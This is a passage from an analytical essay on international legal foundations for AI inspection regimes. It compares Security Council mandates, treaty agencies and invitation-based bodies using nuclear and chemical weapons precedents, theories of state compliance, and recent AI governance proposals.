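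A preparatory commission also cannot settle a dispute that its members want to avoid. The IAEA had one too, and its staff worked into the early hours seven days a week to prepare the agency's budget, headquarters and relations with the UN. But because governments disagreed about what safeguards should cover, the commission said little about them, and the Board had to start that debate after the agency opened.

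The test-ban treaty's preparatory commission has done the most without a treaty in force. It has spent decades building a worldwide network of sensors that can detect nuclear explosions, and the network already works. Until the treaty takes effect, though, inspectors have no right to visit a suspected test site. An AI commission could do similar groundwork before a treaty took effect, but it could not enter a data centre without an invitation.

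A state can also shorten the wait by applying a treaty provisionally, which means agreeing to follow it before being formally bound. The Chemical Weapons Convention takes effect for a new member thirty days after it deposits its papers, which for Syria was 14 October 2013. Syria promised to apply the convention provisionally until then, and inspectors arrived on 1 October. This saved only two weeks, but the first deadline for destroying equipment was just a month after they arrived.

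China and the United States could apply an AI agreement provisionally while their legislatures considered it. They might begin with steps that are easy to reverse, such as exchanging lists of data centres. A state can usually end provisional application by giving notice, so neither side would want to reveal much before the agreement fully bound the other.

### Needing fewer states

How long a treaty takes to enter into force depends partly on how many ratifications it requires and whether particular states must ratify it. The IAEA Statute needed eighteen ratifications and entered into force nine months after it opened for signature. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed sixty-five, from any states, and took more than four years. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty names forty-four states that must all ratify it, so any one of them can block its entry into force indefinitely by not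 ratifying.

A treaty that requires few ratifications can take effect without the countries that matter most. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines needed only forty ratifications and took effect fifteen months after it opened for signature. China, Russia and the United States have never joined, and an AI treaty with the same rule could also take effect without them.

The Chemical Weapons Convention had a better result. A low threshold for entry into force works best when staying out puts a state at a disadvantage. The convention was going to take effect on 29 April 1997 whether or not the United States joined. If it had stayed out, the United States would have had no say in setting up the convention's organization, and its chemical companies would have faced trade restrictions. The Senate approved the convention five days before it took effect, and Russia joined that November.

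States can also start negotiations in a small group. In May 1954 the United States told the Soviet Union that it would create the IAEA with or without Soviet participation. It then drafted the statute with seven friendly governments, which planned to set up the agency first and invite others later. The Soviet Union joined the talks about six months after the group began, although better relations after Stalin's death may have mattered more than the prospect of being left out.

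The later conference had 82 participants, but the drafters had made their text hard to change. Amendments needed a two-thirds majority, and governments had only eight working days to propose them. Countries outside a small drafting group may resent joining the negotiations so late. Several developing countries at the conference compared the safeguards to neo-colonialism, and an AI treaty drafted by a few rich states could draw the same complaint.

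### Compared with the pace of AI

Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months. Almost five years passed between agreement on the text of the Chemical Weapons Convention and its first inspections. At that pace, inspections under an AI treaty would begin between two and nine cycles after negotiators agreed on its text. The 67 days UNSCOM took to begin inspections would fit within one cycle.

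Developers can also build data centres faster than states can negotiate a treaty. According to Finke, the quickest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build. That is less than the 180 days the Chemical Weapons Convention required between its last necessary ratification and its entry into force. A new body could not have been set up on either foundation in time to respond to the five-day break-in at Hugging Face, though an existing inspectorate might have responded in time.

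### Changing the technical rules

How quickly an inspectorate is set up matters less if it can keep its rules up to date. The Council has sometimes updated rules quickly. Its monitoring plans for Iraq took effect the day it approved them in October 1991. But the system for tracking sales of sensitive goods to Iraq, which the same resolution requested, took five years to begin operating. UNSCOM and the IAEA presented a draft in May 1994, the Council adopted it in March 1996, and exporting countries began sending notifications that October.

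Amending a treaty is slow, but a treaty agency can sometimes change its rules without doing so. Governments have amended the IAEA's founding treaty only three times, according to the IAEA's *Statute*, and each amendment concerned the Board of Governors. The Board writes the agency's general inspection rules. In February 1963, two years after approving rules for smaller reactors, the Board extended them, without a dissenting vote, to reactors of any size. India, which had sharply criticized the original rules, did not object. Fischer suggests this may have been because India was buying large reactors from Canada and the United States, and the change let the IAEA apply safeguards to them.

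The Board could not give inspectors new rights in the same way. After its failure in Iraq, the agency took six years to produce the model Additional Protocol, which each state then had to accept separately. The Council widened UNSCOM's access within five months. The Council is therefore faster at granting new powers of entry if no permanent member objects.

The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids some updating because it bans any toxic chemical intended for a prohibited purpose, a rule SIPRI calls the general purpose criterion. A newly invented nerve agent is therefore illegal from the start. The convention also lists chemicals that members must declare and open to inspection, and these lists do need updating. Members first changed them in November 2019, after attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. The change took effect in June 2020, more than two years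 after the attack.

A rule based on purpose would be harder to apply to AI than to chemical weapons. Sarin has no civilian use, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out, but the same chips can train a model for medicine or one for cyberattacks. Inspectors would need a computing threshold instead, and it would have to fall as developers learned to train equally capable models with less computing power.

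The first figures in an AI treaty would probably be wrong. The OPCW based its 1997 budget on members declaring 15,000 plants that made a broad class of organic chemicals, but by the end of the year they had declared 3,589. An AI treaty could require its governing body to review the computing threshold every six months and let the agency's technical staff lower it provisionally between reviews unless a majority of members objected.

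## Whether states obey imposed regimes as readily as those they accepted

Setting up an inspectorate quickly achieves little if governments then ignore it. Compliance pull is how far states obey a rule or body because they accept it as legitimate, apart from any threat of force. If consent strengthens that pull, states should cooperate more with a treaty agency than with a Council-created body that has the same powers.

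### Three explanations of compliance

The American lawyer Thomas Franck opens *Legitimacy in the International System* (1988) with the puzzle of why states so often follow international rules that hardly anyone enforces. In *Fairness in International Law and Institutions*, he argues that states obey partly because they see a rule as the product of a fair process. He names four indicators of legitimacy. Determinacy is how clearly a rule tells states what to do. A 1958 treaty let coastal states claim the seabed as far out as they could exploit it, which ruled out almost nothing, while its 1982 successor set distances and depths. Symbolic validation means the outward marks of authority, such as the blue helmets that protect UN peacekeepers better than their light weapons could. Coherence means treating like cases alike and making exceptions only on a general principle. Adherence is a rule's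 connection to accepted procedures for making rules, which is why Council resolutions begin by citing the Charter and earlier resolutions.

If Franck is right, then when two rules carry the same penalties, states should more often obey the one that does better on these four indicators. Consent is not one of them, though he treats it as historically necessary for a legitimate rule. The Council's order to Iraq was clear and rested on a Charter that Iraq had accepted, but it applied to one country. Resolution 1540 treats all states alike but is vague about the laws it requires. So Franck's theory does not predict that states will always obey treaties better than Council orders.

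In *On Compliance*, the American lawyers Chayes and Chayes (1993) assume that states generally mean to keep their agreements. Officials spend years negotiating terms their government can live with, and afterwards it is easier to follow the rule than to reconsider each time whether it serves their interests. Breaches often result from vague wording, a lack of money or staff, or changed circumstances, so on this view clearer rules and practical help should improve compliance even without penalties. Chayes and Chayes also take endemic violation as a sign that the original bargain ignored the interests of those living under it, which implies that states should breach an imposed regime frequently. They concede that nobody can measure how well states comply in general, since nobody knows, for example, how to weigh Iraq's respect for Turkey's border against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait.

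In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (1996), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom accept that states keep most of their treaties but deny that this makes penalties unnecessary. They argue that states can comply by choosing treaties that require little of them, just as a school orchestra can make few mistakes by choosing easy music. The important measure is therefore a treaty's depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway.

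Their model has two countries that would otherwise charge each other tariffs of 100 per cent. As the agreed tariff cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. In symbols, the treaty holds only if

G ≤ B(δ + δ² + … + δᵀ)

where G is the one-off gain from cheating, B is the benefit the cheat loses in each period of punishment, T is the number of those periods, and δ is how much a benefit one period away is worth today. With δ at 0.95, as in their example, the sum in brackets stays below 19 however long the punishment lasts. A 5 per cent cut needs the threat of two periods of high tariffs. Even the threat of permanent high tariffs cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

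If this is right, deep treaties without strong penalties should be rare or should break down. Downs and colleagues find support in trade, where governments strengthened enforcement as they agreed to deeper cuts. They also point out that the second American-Soviet treaty on strategic arms allowed the two arsenals to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. The 1987 missile treaty is an exception, because it eliminated a whole class of weapons without formal penalties. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet system it restrained no longer exists, but that system lasted four years after the signing. A cap on frontier training runs would also be a deep commitment, so it would be a poor candidate for a treaty without penalties.

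### South Africa and Libya

Iraq fits the enforcement view fairly well, since it obstructed inspectors for years while under an embargo and often gave way only when threatened with bombing. *Detect, Dismantle, and Disarm* groups Iraq with South Africa and Libya because the IAEA had much the same task in all three countries, which was to check that a weapons programme had ended and that routine monitoring was in place.

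South Africa had built six nuclear weapons and part of a seventh when President F. W. de Klerk ordered their dismantling in February 1990. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. In March 1993 de Klerk disclosed the programme, and the government invited the IAEA to examine it. Demetrius Perricos led the inspectors and later ran UNMOVIC. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of interviews from the American national laboratory PNNL, he recalls a letter promising access "anytime, anyplace".

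South Africa kept its word, and the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) records that the team entered every site it asked to see, including some not on the government's list. Inspectors studied thousands of records from the enrichment plant and had outside agencies, including the FBI, check the dates of samples. They concluded that the plant's output matched South Africa's declaration. The government did limit who could read the papers on weapon design, so Perricos and one colleague spent about four days checking them in a vault. *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* notes that Iraq, by contrast, had no say over the inspectors' nationality or equipment.

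But South Africa had concealed the programme at first. Its 1991 declaration to the IAEA did not mention it, according to the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*. *Vérification du nucléaire en Afrique du Sud*, by von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, explains that the declaration had to list the nuclear material but not its past uses. Before de Klerk disclosed the programme in March 1993, officials readily opened former weapons sites but claimed not to know exactly what had happened there. They finished destroying most of the classified papers on 23 March, the day before his announcement.

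Perricos thinks the IAEA would otherwise have had to expose the programme, because South Africa held more highly enriched uranium than its research reactor could explain. He may be relying on hindsight, since the agency's 1992 report mentioned no sign of weapons. Either way, South Africa had given up its weapons before the inspectors arrived and wanted the world to believe it. Its openness is good evidence that inspection is easier when a state is willing, but it does little to show that consent makes states willing. Even with this cooperation, it took the IAEA until its 2010 statement to report that it had found no sign of undeclared nuclear activity in the country.

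Libya was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty while it secretly bought enrichment equipment from Abdul Qadeer Khan's network. It approached the United Kingdom in March 2003, just before the invasion of Iraq. In October Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. On 19 December Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. It then admitted IAEA inspectors, let the United States remove nuclear equipment and joined the Chemical Weapons Convention.

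The Council had not ordered any of this, but Libya was under pressure. It wanted the United States to lift sanctions, and it had just watched American forces overthrow Saddam Hussein. Negotiation let it disarm on terms it could accept, so both consent and coercion probably mattered. Its cooperation was also incomplete. After Muammar Gaddafi fell in 2011, the new authorities declared chemical shells that his government had hidden from the OPCW.

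### Treaty members that cheated

Iraq, Libya and Syria all broke weapons treaties they had joined. South Africa developed biological weapons in the 1980s after ratifying the treaty that banned them. Downs and colleagues give another example from the Washington Naval Treaty, under which a Japanese cruiser and an Italian one were each 20 per cent larger than announced. Vague treaty wording or a lack of money does not explain why a navy would understate the size of its ships.

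Reporting records allow a broader comparison. Nearly every UN member has sent a first report under Resolution 1540, but only about a third of the states that owed early declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention sent them on time. The gap is weak evidence that states obey the Council more readily, because the first figure is a total after 22 years and the second counts only declarations made within a month. The chemical declarations also list stockpiles and plants that inspectors can check, while a 1540 report mostly describes a country's laws.

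A fairer test would compare how soon states passed the laws each regime requires. Slow progress on export controls under Resolution 1540 partly supports Chayes and Chayes, because many of the lagging states are poor. If Chayes and Chayes are right, training and money should close much of that gap without sanctions.

### Why the comparison favours consent

The Council usually imposes inspections on governments that have already refused to cooperate, while treaties attract governments that expect to comply. Suppose that, whatever the source of an inspection rule, 90 out of 100 states would obey it 95 per cent of the time and the other ten would obey it 20 per cent of the time. If the 90 sign a treaty and the Council imposes the rule on the other ten, the treaty will look far more successful, even though consent changed no state's behaviour.

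Negotiators can add to this distortion by choosing easy rules. An AI treaty that required companies to publish safety tests they already run would get almost perfect compliance, but that would be little evidence of whether they would stop a profitable training run.

Following one state over time avoids part of the problem. The Council's monitoring plans for Iraq had little effect until Iraq accepted them, two years after they became binding. The embargo was in force throughout, so acceptance seems to have made a difference. But Iraq accepted the plans partly because it hoped to end the embargo, so consent and pressure are again hard to separate. Syria's new authorities have cooperated under the same treaty and Council resolution that the old government evaded, which suggests that a government's aims probably matter more than the legal foundation of the inspections.

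### The equality objection

The five permanent members can order other states to admit inspectors and veto any such order against themselves. Franck argues that the equality of states is a basic rule of international law, and that treating like cases differently weakens a rule's legitimacy. A government under inspection might therefore feel less obliged to cooperate, and its neighbours might be less willing to punish it for refusing. Pakistan raised a version of this objection to Resolution 1540.

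Defenders of the Council can reply that treaties also create unequal classes of state. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the Council's five permanent members keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to every other party. In 2023 South Africa called for "an end to nuclear apartheid", according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *South Africa*.

Franck accepts some unequal rules, such as trade preferences for the poorest countries, if a general principle justifies them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's exception for nuclear-weapon states is harder to defend because it depends on whether a state had tested a weapon before 1967. But the other members received promises of civilian nuclear cooperation and disarmament talks in return for forgoing weapons, and any state could refuse to join, as India did.

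A treaty can be as unequal as the Council, but it doesn't have to be. The Chemical Weapons Convention required every member to destroy its chemical weapons. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2017 and the United States in 2023. The founders of an AI agency could likewise write one set of rules for all members. The Council cannot remove its own inequality, because any permanent member can block an amendment to the Charter.

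States can resent unequal rules and still obey them. South Africa has stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted the wider inspections of the Additional Protocol in 2002. The equality objection may therefore be a better guide to which new bodies governments will support than to whether they will obey existing ones.

### What developing countries want

Developing countries have raised similar concerns about AI. At the Council's September 2025 debate, Guyana and Somalia warned of "digital colonialism", and Algeria objected to Africa becoming a "lab rat" for new technologies, according to the Stimson Center. At an AI safety summit in Barbados in November 2026, Prime Minister Mia Mottley said every country should have the chance to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants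 called for shared regional pools of AI chips and an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control.

These governments are asking for a share of the technology as well as a say in the rules. An AI treaty could offer both, with seats on the agency's governing body and access to shared chips in return for accepting inspections. This would resemble the nuclear bargain, and the shared data centres would be a natural place to start routine inspections. The Council could encourage such a scheme, but it could not give developing countries an equal vote on its own decisions.

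Most developing countries have little frontier AI to inspect, so winning their support would not get inspectors into the United States and China. Support would matter more in countries such as Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, which already host large data centres. If governments like these saw the rules as a way to keep them dependent, they would have more reason to welcome developers trying to avoid inspection.

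### How to test whether legitimacy matters

A researcher would need to compare similar states that faced the same penalties but had different roles in making the rules. Resolution 1540 allows a small test. Algeria, Angola and Benin sat on the Council in 2004, and African states largely take turns in those seats. If they passed the required laws sooner than comparable neighbours, that would suggest having a say in the rules improves compliance. Three countries are too few for a firm conclusion, but a researcher could repeat the test with other resolutions.

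An AI agency could run a better test by choosing some members by lot to help write the inspection procedures for their own data centres, then extending the same right to the rest a year later. If both groups faced the same penalties and received the same technical help, but inspectors found fewer undeclared chips in the first group, the result would support Franck's explanation. An improvement in declarations only after the agency raised its penalties would favour the explanation given by Downs and colleagues.

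The most persuasive case would be a government that admitted inspectors while it still had something to lose and faced no threat of punishment. South Africa came close, but it melted down the uranium from its bombs before it let inspectors in.

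## What current AI proposals choose, tested on three cases

No public proposal appears to call for the Security Council to create an AI inspectorate. Proposals from 2025 and 2026 either rely on agreements between states or leave the legal foundation open. The most detailed is a draft treaty that gives China and the United States a veto of their own.

### The 2025 draft agreement on superintelligence

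Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025) set out the full text of a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which they define as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity.

The draft bans training runs that take more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, requires approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and allows smaller ones without approval. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, trained before the draft appeared, took about three times the upper limit. Governments would have 120 days to move every large group of AI chips into facilities they had declared. A group is large if it has more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

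Two bodies would run the agreement. A Coalition Technical Body would track chips, monitor training and propose changes to the technical rules. An Executive Council, at first just China and the United States, would appoint the technical body's head and set its budget. The Executive Council would act only by consensus, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change a computing threshold at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both governments approved it.

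Any party could request a challenge inspection, but China and the United States would both have to approve it. The host would then have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, and officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. No country would have to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

Scher and colleagues took the idea from the Chemical Weapons Convention, and their version is stronger in that it allows searches of people and faster entry. But the convention's voting rule makes an inspection hard to stop, and they reversed it. The convention also bars the accused country from voting, but their draft does not, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of their own sites.

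A treaty therefore avoids the veto only if its drafters don't include one. This draft would reduce the number of governments with a veto from five to two, but those two host most of the relevant data centres. Scher and colleagues argue that the rules should reflect where power over AI lies, and that a small council can change them faster. They may also be right that neither country would join on other terms.

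The veto does less damage at declared data centres. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be present and give written approval for any training run above 10²² operations, so a refusal by either would stop the training rather than the inspection. The technical body would also pass everything it learned to both governments. The veto would protect a cheat at undeclared sites, where challenge inspections would matter most.

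Barring the accused country from the vote would fix this, but with only two members, each country could then order inspections of its rival on its own. The limit of 20 inspections a year might make that tolerable.

The draft's enforcement provisions would let any party take "Protective Actions" against a country about to build superintelligence, whether or not that country had joined. These include cyberattacks, seizing chips and, as a last resort, military strikes. Except in emergencies, parties would first try other measures, such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council.

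Scher and colleagues base this on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which is a weak foundation. Article 51 refers to an armed attack, and a training run is not one. The parties could promise not to retaliate against each other, but they could not waive the rights of a country that has not joined, and the Charter prevails over other treaties. A lawful strike on such a country would probably need the Security Council's authorization, so even this treaty might depend on the Council.

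### Proposals that leave the legal form open

On 23 November 2026, at a summit in Barbados, Secretary-General António Guterres called on UN members to develop within a year a "globally inclusive and principles-based multilateral framework" for managing AI risks. The framework would have "independent and credible oversight", according to AFP's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Guterres suggested starting with shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight.

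Guterres did not say whether the framework should be a treaty, an Assembly resolution or a set of voluntary principles, or whether the overseers could enter a data centre. The next day he told the Security Council that governments should build cooperation through the Assembly's Global Dialogue and scientific panel. In the same speech he asked for a "legally binding instrument" on autonomous weapons, Xinhua reported, so he may have left the form of the AI framework open on purpose. An Assembly resolution would be easier to finish by his deadline than a treaty. He leaves office at the end of December, and UN members had not yet chosen his successor when he spoke.

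The experts and company heads who addressed the Council on 23 September were no more specific about legal form. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's AI panel, asked for a common definition of AI incidents, a shared system for reporting them, and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. According to Stanciuc, he also called for licensing frontier AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted common standards for measuring what models can do, and secure channels for governments and technical experts to share information about threats.

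Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, came closest to proposing inspection. He suggested narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Xinhua reported that he also wanted evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess frontier models and check that others were keeping their commitments. Those systems would need some right of access, but Amodei is not reported to have said who should grant it.

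At the same meeting, the United Kingdom said it would seek a single set of safety standards through the G20, a group of large economies that it will chair next year (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). The G20 has no treaty and no inspectors, so its standards would depend on national governments.

The Paris Call of 9 November relies on national governments too. The version in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Developers promise to be able to shut down their models, even during training, and to meet safety standards overseen by national authorities. Governments promise whistleblowers a confidential way to report serious risks. On international arrangements, the signatories agree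 only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

The declaration is not binding. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that China, the United States, Google and Meta did not sign it, and that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said it lacked teeth. The declaration's whistleblower channels could still help an inspectorate, because employees may be the only people who can reveal an undeclared training run.

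Most researchers who want an inspectorate, including Finke and the Uppsala researchers, assume that states would agree to it. So, probably, do most people who call for an "IAEA for AI". In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage says such a body would need access to data centres and a reputation for caring only about the facts.

### Four designs

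The cases below compare four designs, and assume that each already has trained inspectors:

- **A Council-created body** is a standing unit that the Security Council must vote to send to a particular country.
- **A treaty agency** follows the chemical weapons rules on challenge inspections. All five permanent members have joined it, which is a generous assumption.
- **An Assembly-created body** goes only where governments invite it.
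- **A treaty agency with a Council mandate** is the same treaty agency, but the Council can also order a state to admit it.

### An undeclared cluster in a small state outside the treaty

Suppose a foreign company has installed 20,000 frontier chips in a small country that never joined the AI treaty.

| Design | Who may order entry | Who can block it | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council-created body | The Security Council | Any permanent member, by veto | Monitoring, until the Council ends it or the mandate expires |
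| Treaty agency | Nobody | The host, by not inviting inspectors | Members' chip sales records and trade restrictions |
| Assembly-created body | Nobody | The host, by not inviting inspectors | A report based on outside evidence |
| Treaty agency with a Council mandate | The Security Council | Any permanent member, by veto | No right of entry once the mandate ends, unless the host joins the treaty |

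Much would depend on who owned the chips, since the United States would probably veto an inspection of an American company's cluster. If no permanent member had a stake in the cluster, this would be the case best suited to the Council, because the host would be legally required to open the site and would have little power to resist pressure.

In Iraq, the IAEA could fall back on an ordinary safeguards agreement. The AI agency would have no such agreement with a country outside the AI treaty, so a Council mandate would leave it in a weaker position. Negotiators could follow the Syrian example and have the country join the treaty as part of the settlement, so that the agency would keep some right of entry after the Council's order ended.

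The treaty agency might get in without the Council, because a small country that imports its chips could lose its supply. Members could offer the country future chips in return for inviting the agency in. Scher and colleagues expect China and the United States to bring in nearly every other country with a mix of benefits and sanctions. Cutting off supplies would work more slowly, since the 20,000 chips already in the building would keep running.

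Inspectors would also have to find the cluster. Brundage thinks it may be feasible to track the ten largest data centres but much harder to track the top hundred or thousand. The 16-chip limit in the MIRI draft would be harder still to police.

### A suspected breach in a permanent member's data centre

Now suppose a whistleblower reports a forbidden training run at a declared data centre in China or the United States.

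| Design | Who may order entry | Who can block it | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council-created body | The Security Council, if the accused allows it | The accused, by veto | The whistleblower's evidence |
| Treaty agency | Any member, by requesting a challenge inspection | Three-quarters of the agency's council, or the accused by breaking the treaty | A finding, or proof that the accused refused entry |
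| Assembly-created body | Nobody | The accused, by not inviting inspectors | A report based on outside evidence |
| Treaty agency with a Council mandate | Any treaty member, because the accused would veto a Council order | The same as for the treaty agency | The same as for the treaty agency |

The treaty agency does best, but only if its treaty leaves out a veto. Under the chemical rules, the accused government could keep inspectors out only by openly breaking its promise, which would give other members clear grounds to respond. Under the MIRI draft, it could refuse them lawfully, and other members would be left with a suspicion they could not test.

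Even a state without a veto can shut inspectors out. In September 2026 the United Kingdom told the IAEA's Board that Iran had recently given inspectors no access to any nuclear facility and had prevented all on-site checks (UK government, *NPT safeguards agreement with Iran*, 2026). Iran is still bound by its safeguards agreement. The Board can find that Iran has broken the agreement, but it cannot force Iran to let inspectors in.

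Brundage drew a related lesson when Iran was under attack. The bombing went ahead even though almost nobody doubted the IAEA's main conclusions about Iran's nuclear programme. Inspectors can establish what a government has done, but other governments still have to decide how to respond.

Challenge inspections could also be too slow. Brundage says that some dangerous changes to an AI system might take only hours or even seconds, though nobody knows yet. If so, an inspection that reached the data centre after a day and a half would come too late. Inspectors already on site, as in the MIRI draft, would have a better chance of noticing in time.

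### A member that gives notice of withdrawal after inspectors catch it cheating

In the last case, inspectors find records of a forbidden training run, and the next day the government announces that it is leaving the treaty.

| Design | Who may order entry | Who can block it | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council-created body | The Security Council | Any permanent member, by veto | Monitoring under the Council's order, which leaving the treaty does not affect |
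| Treaty agency | The agency, until the notice period ends | The departing state, by breaking the treaty | The evidence already collected, but no right of entry |
| Assembly-created body | Nobody | The departing state, by withdrawing its invitation at any time | The evidence already collected |
| Treaty agency with a Council mandate | The agency during the notice period, then the Council | Any permanent member, by vetoing the order | The agency's right of entry, under the Council's order |

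If a state withdrew, a treaty agency would keep its rights there only until the notice period ended, which is four months in Finke's agreement and twelve in the MIRI draft. The MIRI draft also requires the departing state to send its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment abroad, under control that the Executive Council approves, or to disable them permanently. Scher and colleagues concede that they know of no other withdrawal clause that goes this far. A government just caught cheating would be unlikely to comply, and nobody could readily force China or the United States to do so.

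A Council mandate is most useful here. If the Council acted before the notice period ended, the inspectors would never have to leave. An order issued while inspectors were still on site might work better than the one North Korea received years after leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because the state would have to defy the Council to expel them, though it might still do so.

If a permanent member were withdrawing, or protecting a state that was, the others could rely only on the notice period and whatever they had arranged in advance. Scher and colleagues suggest keeping important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could seize it if its owner withdrew, and building chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing a licence. A refusal to renew the licence would shut down the departing state's chips, whereas a refusal to renew a Council mandate ends the inspections.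 But a government could also refuse to renew the licence of a rival that had kept every rule, so China and the United States would need considerable trust in each other to accept the arrangement.
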